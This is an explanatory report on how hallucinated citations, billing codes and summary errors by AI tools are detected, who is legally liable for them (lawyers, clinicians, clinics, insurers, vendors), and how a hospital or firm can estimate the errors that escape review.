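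In the Prince case, Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented some of the companies in the dispute, found Sullivan & Cromwell's errors. Law360 reports that earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller lawyers had apologized to a court in Washington for failing to catch hallucinations in a draft by a lawyer at a firm they were working with. Different lawyers were probably involved in the two cases, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that an opponent opens the cited cases hoping to find a mistake, while a colleague expects to find none.

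Expertise probably matters a great deal once a reviewer has the claim and the source side by side, and much less before that. None of these experiments compared experts with novices, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Looking up cases and quotations

The simplest check on a legal citation is to look it up. A program extracts the volume and page, searches a database and compares the name it finds with the name in the brief. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that this can catch nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Checking a quotation, a page number or a holding requires the text of the opinion.

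Database lookup can fail to find a real case. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used ChatGPT. CourtListener, a free database, had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly because those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A program that treated every failed search as a fabrication would therefore wrongly flag about one real citation in ten.

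A language model can do better if it searches other sources before deciding. Liu and colleagues tested several models as agents that could search CourtListener, read opinions and use the web. They used short excerpts from those old briefs, half of them with planted errors, and 300 older model-written statements of what cases had held. Of 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%.

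The GPT-5 agent found every nonexistent case, every mismatched name and 95.2% of the altered quotations, in which the researchers had replaced one or two words with synonyms. Claude Code found 71.7% of the altered quotations. An ordinary text search would check quotations more dependably than either agent if the full opinion is available and the program allows for legitimate changes such as words in square brackets. But about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

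The agents also found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 instead of 276, so automated checking would have been useful even before language models existed.

### Checking whether the case supports the claim

The *Farris* brief would have passed a lookup because its cases were real. Catching its misstated holdings requires comparing the brief with the decisions it cites. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent found 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and Claude Code found 66.4%. More than half of these errors came from the older model-written statements and may be easier to spot than a newer model's mistakes.

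Verma ran a stricter test of the same skill. Fourteen model configurations received a passage from a court opinion or brief and the text it cited, and judged whether the citation supported the claim. Verma replaced some citations with an unrelated case, some with another case cited nearby, and some with a different page of the same case. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. On court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% of the nearby cases but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages.

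When models failed to catch a wrong page number in a citation, it was usually because the cited page discussed the right topic. A wrong page number is less serious than a wrong holding, since the case may support the claim a few pages later. The failure is still worrying because the false statements in *Farris* were also on the right topic, and a model could accept them for the same reason.

A stricter checker raises more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of citations to the wrong page but also flagged 13.1% of the correct citations. In a brief with 50 citations, one of them to the wrong page, it would raise about six false alarms and have a 60% chance of flagging the real error. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise two false alarms and have a 36.5% chance of flagging the error. When told to verify support on the exact page, the models caught more errors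 and raised more false alarms.

After enough false alarms, a lawyer may start to dismiss the checker's warnings. A lawyer may also wrongly assume that all the citations in a brief without warnings are sound. The GPT-5 agent ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and it sometimes stopped before it had checked every citation. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. A checker should therefore list the citations it didn't finish checking, so that nobody assumes they passed.

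Newer or larger models were not reliably better at catching errors. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither study includes the models released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Validating codes and claims

Billing codes are easier to look up than court decisions because the official list is complete. A program can reject any ICD-10-CM code that isn't on the current year's list or is too general to bill. For example, M62.83 stands for muscle spasm, but a claim needs a longer code such as M62.830, muscle spasm of the back. Checking codes against the list takes almost no effort, and it would have stopped the one in eight GPT-4 answers that Soroush and colleagues found were nonexistent codes.

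This check is still needed with retrieval, because a model given the right part of the code list still writes the answer itself. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used fictional notes to test small open models that a clinic could run on its own computers. Retrieval helped the models find some codes they had otherwise missed, but it often filled their input with code lists and lowered overall accuracy. Adding worked examples to the prompt also made the results worse and often led to hallucinations.

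Nearly all the models' answers had the correct file format, but many of the codes were wrong. A hospital that only tested whether its billing software accepted the model's output would have seen almost no errors. These models were small. The larger models from late 2025 in the orthopedic study invented no codes, so looking up whether each code exists may now catch fewer mistakes than it did in 2023.

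Checking a code against the code list won't catch a real code that is wrong for the patient, such as G56.02 (left) after surgery on the right hand. A claim edit, an automatic rule that compares parts of a claim, might catch it by flagging a left-hand diagnosis paired with the modifier RT (right). But if the model misread the side once and used that side for both the diagnosis and the modifier, the claim would be consistent and pass the edit, and the error could be found only by checking the operative note.

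### A second look at the codes

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could catch such errors by rereading the note. A model first suggests codes. Ordinary software then collects similar codes from the official list, including "siblings" that differ only in the last detail, such as the side of the body. Finally, a model rereads the note and picks the code whose description fits best.

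In one case, the note described pain in the left knee, but the model suggested M25.561, the code for the right knee. A second review corrected it to M25.562, an error that a simple lookup would have missed because both codes are valid.

The average benefit of verification was small and depended on how good the first answer was. The results cover models from 2024 and use F1, which penalizes both missing and extra codes. Verification raised Claude 3 Haiku's F1 from 41.6% to 47.2%, but after Yuan and colleagues trained Haiku on 67 coded notes, it added only 0.7 points. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was almost unchanged, at 55.6% before verification and 55.5% after. Yuan and colleagues credit their verification pipeline with a gain of up to 16 points for Haiku, but about 15 of those came from the training.

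A verifier can also replace right answers with wrong ones. When the correct code was always among the candidates, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 82.2% of the time. If a coder is right 90% of the time and this verifier makes the final choice for every code, accuracy will fall. It might work better to have the verifier flag disagreements for a person to settle, but Yuan and colleagues did not test that.

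The system could not correct some errors. It searches near the codes it already has, so it can't add a diagnosis that the model missed completely. Even perfect choices among the candidates would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 only to 66.4%. In another case, a model mistook a routine hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and added a diabetes code. Comparing that code with similar ones would mostly turn up codes for other kinds of diabetes.

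Yuan and colleagues found that the models tended to add too many codes. They consider this better than leaving codes out, because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. That is probably true for a careful coder with the note open, but when the coder is hurried, a list that already contains every plausible diagnosis is likely to increase coding intensity.

### Checking a summary against the record

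Some products link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from, so a reader can check the sentence with one click instead of searching the chart. For example, a reader who follows the link for "severe narrowing" can see whether the cardiologist wrote "severe" or "moderate." The link doesn't prove that the sentence is right, and links don't help with omissions, because information left out of the summary has no link.

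Links to sources also help catch errors only if people open them. Legal IT Insider mentions an online commenter on the Sullivan & Cromwell letter who pointed out that most AI tools now link their citations, which makes them easy to check. Nobody outside the firm knows whether its tool linked its citations.

A second model can make the comparison instead, as in Stanford's estimate of errors in ChatEHR. In 2024, Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 detected hallucinations in patient summaries clearly better than the usual automatic methods. They also found that common automatic scores for summaries, which mostly measure overlap with a doctor's version, were poor indicators of accuracy. A hospital relying on those scores to monitor its summaries could miss a serious problem.

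A model used to check a draft may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote it, particularly if they are the same model. It may accept "drug allergy" where the note has "possible drug reaction," for the same reason that Verma's models accepted a page on the right topic. Stanford's MedAgentBrief checked its own drafts for hallucinations, and doctors then reported far fewer hallucinations than inaccuracies or omissions. This is consistent with the check working best on statements that have no basis, but there was no version without the check to compare against, so we can't tell how much it helped.

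To find omissions, the judge has to work from the record to the summary, like the program that Lin and colleagues trained. That program gave physicians specific sentences to judge, much as Verma gave the legal analysts specific citations. This seems a more promising use of experts' time than asking them whether a whole summary looks right.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table's entries for models and people are rough judgments, because catch rates vary with the model, the task and the time available.

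| Error | Lookup in a case database or code list | Quotation search or claim edit | Second model with the source | Person with the source open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case or code | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| False quotation from a real case | No | Yes, if the full text is available | Usually | Yes |
| Misstated holding of a real case | No | No | Often | Usually |
| Valid code for the wrong side | No | Only if it conflicts with the rest of the claim | Sometimes | Usually |
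| Unsupported statement in a summary | No | No | Often | Usually |
| Fact missing from a summary | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| One-sided drift | No | No | Not from one document | Not from one document |

The last column assumes that the person compares the draft with the source. A rule requiring human review does not guarantee this. For example, WISeR requires a clinician to review every denial, but a clinician who read only a summary of the chart would satisfy that rule.

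Adding checks helps less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose a brief contains ten misstated holdings and no invented cases. Three databases would confirm that every case exists, and all ten errors would remain. If two people each caught half of the errors independently, about two or three would remain. But more would remain if the second reviewer relaxed because the first had already approved the brief, or if both skipped the long opinions. Dividing the work can reduce this problem, because software can look up every case and match every quotation, leaving the lawyer more time to read what the courts decided.

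## Who answers for an error

When an error gets past every check, the person or organization whose name is on the document is usually the first to answer for it under the law. A lawyer answers for a brief, a doctor for a discharge summary, a clinic for a claim and an insurer for a denial. The companies that sell or build the models rarely pay. The rules differ in what an accuser has to prove, and an injured client or patient who wins on every point may still recover little.

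### The lawyer who signs

American lawyers have a duty of competence, which includes understanding the tools they use, and a duty of candor, which forbids knowingly making false statements to a court. In federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports the arguments. Courts can also punish abuse of their process under their inherent power.

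In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for false authority in a brief, however it got there. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with 30 years' experience, was defending a change to military health coverage. Derence Fivehouse, who had sued over the change, noticed that Renfer's brief contained invented quotations and misstated what real cases had decided. Renfer first told the court that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. In March 2026 he admitted under questioning that he had used AI to replace a draft he had saved over, and said he had done so in a panic. The judge didn't believe that he had panicked, because he had more than a week left before his deadline.

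Renfer argued that the errors were unintentional because he had meant to check the text. The judge answered that Renfer had chosen to use AI and to file the result, and that it is now foreseeable that these tools will invent authority. A lawyer who hands over research and writing to AI "assumes the risk that its output will contain fictitious authority." The judge found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that Renfer had acted knowingly. That stretches the usual meaning of "knowingly", since someone who skips a check doesn't know what it would have found. Renfer's repeated silence about AI probably made the finding easier to reach.

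The judge relied on the court's inherent power instead of Rule 11 because Renfer's legal arguments were valid even though his quotations were false. Renfer had already lost his job, so the judge limited the sanction to a public reprimand.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined Heather Hersh $2,500. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases," so the judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the quotations there. They concluded that she had used AI for most or all of the brief and had not checked it.

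### What the lawyer does next

Elrod writes that Hersh would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The table compares her case with four other federal cases from 2026. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) discusses *Dec*, and *The AI Sanction Wave* (ComplexDiscovery) describes *Whiting*.

| Case | The lawyer's response | Result |
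|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Simmons* | Reported the invented cases on her own initiative | Permission to file a corrected document |
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Accepted responsibility | Admonishment |
| *United States v. Farris* | Admitted AI use when the court asked | No fee, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Gave evasive answers | $2,500 fine |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Two lawyers refused to comply with an order to explain | $15,000 fine each, plus the opponents' legal fees and double costs |

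Honesty helps, but the lawyer in *Farris* was honest and arguably lost more than Hersh did. Bobb explains the difference between *Farris* and *Dec* by the harm done. The errors in *Farris* delayed a publicly funded criminal appeal, while those in *Dec* were in a routine passage and did not affect the outcome. Neither court required proof of bad faith. The *Whiting* lawyers also had disciplinary records, and the court never said that AI had produced their false citations, so their fines reflect more than a failure to check one brief. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge hearing a case in Delaware, declined in August to sanction a lawyer who explained his AI errors and appreciated how serious they were.

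A lawyer can be punished much more heavily for dishonesty about an error than for the error itself. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), when a federal judge asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a contempt hearing she offered three other cases, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The judge ordered her to pay $7,500.

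Payne (2026) reports in *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases* that the court listed a dishonest or selfish motive and a pattern of misconduct among the aggravating factors. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute the lawyer had neglected, so the suspension can't show what the penalty would be for four false citations alone, or even for lying about them.

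### New promises to the court

The Fifth Circuit considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It received 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and it dropped the idea. Other courts adopted their own rules. Yeary (2026) reports that the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI on a brief's first page, while the Western District of North Carolina prohibits its use in filings. A lawyer who works in several courts could easily break one of these rules even if the brief is accurate.

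The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) replaced local AI rules with a statewide rule on the accuracy of citations. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited." Penalties for violations range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Florida's lower courts can no longer require filers to disclose AI use.

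The older promise that a document has good grounds depends on the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief," but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. A court apparently needs to find only that a citation was false, not that the signer knew it, although it can still choose whether to punish. The rule less clearly covers the *Farris* errors, because a real case with the right volume and page is arguably "accurately cited" even if the brief misstates its holding.

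From January 2027, the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation (Henderson (2026), *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). For violations, the court can strike a document, treat an issue as waived or dismiss an appeal. Connecticut's state judges also require filers to verify AI-produced evidence (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*), and a Pennsylvania committee was weighing a verification rule in November (Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026)).

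A certificate may prompt a careless lawyer to check. It probably does little about a lawyer who believes that somebody else already has.

### Supervisors and local counsel

Lawyers must make reasonable efforts to supervise junior lawyers and staff. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the same duties to AI tools. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit found that the lawyer had fallen short because he relied on "staff," instead of himself or another lawyer, to supervise the AI-generated draft.

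An office ban on AI doesn't remove a lawyer's duty to check citations. The Oregon lawyer William Ghiorso told a state appeals court that his office had a policy against using AI for drafting or research, although it had used AI to outline the brief in question. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, his staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, so they tried ordinary search engines and copied citations from what looked like real legal analysis.

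Oregon courts set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. Ghiorso's brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, which would have brought the penalty to $16,500, but the court limited it to $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Local counsel have a less settled role. A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court only alongside a lawyer who belongs to that court's bar. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the visiting lawyer filed briefs with 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. His local counsel, Mr. Murphy, had not reviewed the briefs and said he didn't know he had to.

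The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) quotes a judge's ruling that local counsel does not ordinarily have to confirm the visiting lawyer's citations. But the court's rules required Murphy, the local counsel, to "meaningfully participate" in the case. He reviewed nothing, even though the judge had warned him after an earlier mistake and he had "serious concerns" about the client and the other lawyer. The judge found this willful and ordered him to pay $14,205.66, which was 15% of the opponents' fees and costs.

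A federal magistrate judge in Delaware treated local counsel more gently in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules over a brief with false authorities, but only two received $3,000 sanctions. Local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. Murphy had ignored a warning and then denied that checking was his job. Both differences probably mattered, so the Delaware ruling doesn't mean that receiving a draft late is a defense.

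Organizations are often harder to hold responsible than the people in them. The judge in *Fivehouse* ordered both Renfer and the US Attorney's Office to explain themselves but sanctioned only Renfer. By then the office had told its lawyers to verify every quotation personally and to take two ethics courses.

### The clinician who signs a summary

A patient who sues over a wrong discharge summary generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and harmed her as a result. Suppose the summary omits the blood thinner she was put on in her second week in the hospital, her family doctor prescribes a painkiller that is dangerous with it, and she has a serious bleed. She can sue the hospital doctor because he signed the summary, and usually the hospital too if it employs him.

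He might answer that he reviewed the draft as carefully as other doctors do. Expert witnesses normally tell the court what reasonable doctors do, so if doctors commonly skim AI drafts, the standard of care could drop, at least until a court rules that skimming is unreasonable. He might also argue that the family doctor should have asked the patient what she was taking. Published malpractice rulings on AI-written summaries are hard to find, so it is unclear how courts will treat these arguments.

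Some lawmakers have started to specify who must review AI output. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records it creates. Unsigned summaries leave a bigger gap in accountability, because the doctor who relied on one may be the only person the patient can easily sue.

### The clinic that submits the claim

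In billing, the main federal law is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to submit one, if the falsehood matters to payment. A clinic acts "knowingly" if it knows the claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether the claim is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. In a 2023 case against the SuperValu pharmacy chain, the US Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on what a reasonable person could have believed.

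If a clinic submits a coding tool's suggestions to Medicare without auditing any, an occasional wrong code is an honest mistake or at worst negligence, which isn't enough for liability under the False Claims Act. The case against the clinic is stronger if the vendor told it to review every code and it switched the review off. If a coder then emails the manager ten visits billed as 99214 whose notes support only 99213, and the manager tells her to leave the setting alone, after that the clinic would find it hard to deny deliberate ignorance. It must also investigate and return any overpayments within a legal deadline or face liability for keeping them.

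The penalties can far exceed the overpayment. If 100 visits were each overbilled by $40, Medicare lost $4,000. The act triples that to $12,000 and adds a penalty of at least $14,308 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim, or about $1.4 million for all 100. Settlements are usually far lower. The coder could also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, so a case is more likely to come from her than from an outside auditor.

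This law fits unsupported codes much better than it fits one-sided drift, where the government may be unable to identify a single false claim.

Recent enforcement has concerned older software and ordinary data mining, not language models. In 2025 the Justice Department sued Vohra Wound Physicians, alleging that the company had programmed its record software to bill Medicare for a more expensive surgical procedure regardless of what its doctors had done. Vohra settled for $24 million. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that they had searched patients' records for possible diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them after visits, which raised Medicare Advantage payments. The settlements did not establish liability, but both cases targeted a system for producing codes, and the government could bring a similar case over a language model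 that someone had told to find more revenue.

### The insurer that denies a request

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care for reasons of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in the review, but the tool must account for the patient's own history and circumstances, and state regulators can inspect it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed laws with similar aims. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

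These laws, like WISeR's requirement for clinician review, are easy to satisfy on paper. To prove a violation, a regulator has to show that the clinician did not really make the decision, and SB 1120 sets no minimum time for reading a file.

State laws also miss many patients. About two thirds of American workers with employer coverage are in plans their employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. If such a plan wrongly denies care, the patient can usually sue for the treatment or its cost, but not for the harm from going without it.

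A federal rule specific to Medicare Advantage requires a physician or other suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, the judge let the families pursue claims that the company had broken its contract with members, but Medicare law blocked most of their other claims. The families therefore have to prove what the policy documents promised, and showing that the algorithm was inaccurate would not be enough.

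### Vendors and developers

A lawyer who gets false citations from a product sold to lawyers is still responsible for them. In January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia sanctioned two lawyers over a motion with eight false citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) quotes a description of the product that supplied them as one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools." The lead lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The sanctions did not cover the vendor, which was not before the court.

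The lawyer could try to recover the money from the vendor, but the contract usually makes this difficult. In its December 2024 terms for individual users, OpenAI tells them to check output before relying on it and caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone on a $20 monthly plan, the cap is $240, compared with the $94,704.38 in fees and costs in *Couvrette*. A hospital or large firm can negotiate better terms.

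An injured patient never agreed to that cap and could sue the vendor directly. She would have to show that the product was defective or the vendor careless, and that this caused her injury even though a doctor was supposed to review the output. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly include software. They cover injuries but not purely financial losses, so they would help a patient with a bleed more than a client who lost a lawsuit.

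False advertising is easier to prove. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarized hospital records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. A vendor can also violate the False Claims Act by causing its customers to submit false claims. The record-software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million in 2017 to settle such allegations, though they did not involve AI.

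Plaintiffs who sue a model's developer have a longer chain of cause and effect to prove. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license. A woman who had settled her claim against the insurer used the chatbot to draft 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices after her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. ComplexDiscovery reports that Nippon wants OpenAI to pay about $300,000 in legal fees and that OpenAI calls the complaint meritless. The insurer has to explain why OpenAI is responsible, not the woman who chose to file the documents.

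In an earlier Georgia case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the company's disclaimers. It also considered that the journalist had not believed the output. If other courts reason the same way, a developer's warning to check everything will shift responsibility toward the people expected to check.

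### What insurance leaves out

Malpractice insurance covers many professional mistakes, but lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so a sanctioned lawyer may have to pay out of pocket. Insurers have also begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that can apply to professional liability.

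An insurance exclusion hurts the victim as well as the policyholder. If a small clinic's policy excludes anything arising from AI, a patient who wins a large judgment may be unable to collect it from the clinic, even though the policy would have covered the same mistake made without AI.

### Whether the signer is the right person to blame

Critics of signer liability can argue that it punishes the person with the least control over the system. The vendor decides whether a draft marks its uncertain sentences, and the hospital decides how many minutes a doctor gets to read it. In the experiments on human review, even trained doctors missed many or most of the planted errors, so the rule relies on careful review that often doesn't happen. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of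 a crash.

The usual argument for holding the signer responsible is that clients and patients need someone whose duty they can rely on without knowing how the software works. A tenant whose lawyer cites a fake case shouldn't have to prove whether the search, the model or a paralegal failed, which can be nearly impossible, as the WISeR denials showed. The signer can also stop the error at the last moment. The *Fivehouse* judge added that excusing lawyers who fail to verify would encourage irresponsible use and leave courts without an effective way to police it.

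That defense is strongest for court filings. Looking up a citation takes minutes, a lawyer can refuse to sign, and neither the vendor nor the developer knows what the brief is for. The defense is weaker for a discharge summary, where omissions are much harder to find. There it would be fairer to hold the hospital responsible too, since it set the doctor's schedule and chose the product. The patient could still rely on the doctor's signature, and the hospital would have a reason to buy a better tool or give the doctor more time.

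It is unclear whether punishing signers prevents errors. The court in *Whiting* set high fines because smaller ones had not stopped false citations. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Oliver Roberts, points out that the federal courts keep no central record of these sanctions. Without one, nobody can say whether larger fines, bar referrals or disclosure rules work best. Roberts wants Congress to require yearly statistics, as it already does for some sanctions in bankruptcy cases.

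### Who bears the loss

Lawyers' errors often harm their clients. The judge in *Couvrette* dismissed the case and imposed a $15,500 penalty on the visiting lawyer (Mealey's, *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). The client may have been partly to blame, since the court found that she might have helped generate the false material. The workers in *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a wage dispute, seem to have had no part in the error. Their lawyer paid only $250, but the judge also struck the motion to approve their settlement, which delayed it (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

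People without lawyers bear the risk of errors themselves. Courts have treated parties' false citations very differently. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed one petition because of them, but in another case it fined a party $500 and let the party file a corrected document (OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026)).

Fines rarely compensate anyone. Hersh's $2,500 went to the court, and Renfer's reprimand did not pay Fivehouse for the time he spent exposing the errors. An award of legal fees repays the opponent, but not the lawyer's own client. A client who sues for malpractice usually has to prove that she would have won the original case, and then has to collect the money. The Ohio couple with the roofing dispute won $625,000 from Wilson in a matter unrelated to AI, but she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing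 in March 2026.

Medicare or the insurer bears the first loss from a billing error, but taxpayers, premium payers and patients who owe part of the bill eventually cover much of it. A patient who wins an appeal against a denial gets the treatment but usually no compensation for the weeks of pain before it. A patient harmed by an omission from her summary may never learn that anything was missing, and then nobody is held responsible.

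## How to evaluate a deployment

A hospital or law firm is responsible for its paperwork, so it needs to know how many harmful errors it sends out. The number depends on the model, the software around it, the people who check the drafts and the time they have. A deployment-level evaluation tests all of these together on real work and counts the errors in the documents that are sent.

### What benchmark scores measure

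A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results by the same rule. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 135 office tasks, such as requesting prior authorization or appealing a denied claim, in imitations of a hospital record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. It checks 1,698 separate steps across these tasks. GPT-5.4 got the most steps right, at 82.8%, but no agent completed more than 36.3% of the tasks.

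Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) that the gap surprised him. It would be even larger if each step succeeded or failed independently. The average task has 12 or 13 steps, so an agent that got each one right 82.8% of the time would finish only about one such task in ten. The April scores are out of date, since Steel.dev's leaderboard, *HealthAdminBench* (2026), listed Claude Mythos 5 at 51.9% in June.

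A hospital can't convert either figure into a rate of escaped errors, meaning errors still present when the work goes out, because the score counts minor and serious failures equally and no employee checks the agent's work before scoring. An agent fails a task if it omits a note from the record, which might take up five minutes of a colleague's time. It also fails if it sends an order with invalid documents when it should have stopped, which could delay a patient's equipment for weeks.

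A single score can also hide how consistently an agent fails. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 75 simulated tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the Claude Code software, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. On reviews for an insurer, it succeeded in 41.3% of attempts and completed 40.0% of the tasks all three times, so it mostly failed on the same cases. On care management, which includes contacting patients, it succeeded in 24.0% of attempts but completed only 4.0% of the tasks all three times. Reviewers could learn to watch for a type of case that always fails, but they would have more trouble anticipating failures that vary from one attempt to the next.

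Legal benchmarks show a similar gap between meeting most criteria and meeting all of them. Harvey, which sells legal AI, created a benchmark in which a piece of work passes only if it meets every criterion the experts set. *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 7.1%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version in July, in which Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks.

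Artificial Analysis has since revised its version so that work containing a material hallucination scores zero. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models with the fewest material hallucinations, at about three per 100 tasks. A law firm would still need to know whether its lawyers would catch them.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable. Vals AI (2026) also runs a version of Harvey's benchmark, and in November it listed the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at only 5.00%. That score doesn't show that the newer model is worse at legal work.

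*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) asks benchmark makers to state the activity the benchmark represents, the setting they tested, the work product they required and the result they scored. A buyer reading a benchmark score can compare each of these with the office where the model will be used. The setting will usually differ most, because the office has reviewers, deadlines and incomplete records.

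### From a draft error to an escaped error

The share of documents that go out with a harmful error depends on how often drafts contain one and how often the check finds it:

escaped error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model drafts 20,000 discharge summaries a year for a hospital, 4% of the drafts contain a harmful error, and the doctors who sign them catch 70% of these errors. Then 800 drafts a year contain a harmful error, the doctors correct 560, and 240 go out uncorrected.

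A benchmark can at best help estimate the error rate. A better model could even let more errors through if doctors came to trust it and checked less. If the error rate fell to 2% but the share of errors doctors caught fell to 30%, they would miss 280 errors.

The hospital can measure the catch rate by seeding the drafts with known errors. If the doctors find 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few seeds the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%, so roughly 150 to 350 errors could go undetected each year. The 4% error rate is uncertain too. If it came from finding 20 faulty drafts among 500, its interval is about 2.6% to 6.1%. Combining the extremes of both intervals, which are unlikely to occur together, widens the range to about 100 to 530 undetected errors a year.

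The seeds also have to resemble the errors the model makes. Suppose doctors catch 90% of fabrications but only 30% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 60% and predict that 320 of the 800 errors would escape. But if 700 of the 800 were omissions, 500 would escape. A hospital should therefore take its seeds from errors that earlier audits found, in about the same proportions, or report a separate catch rate for each kind.

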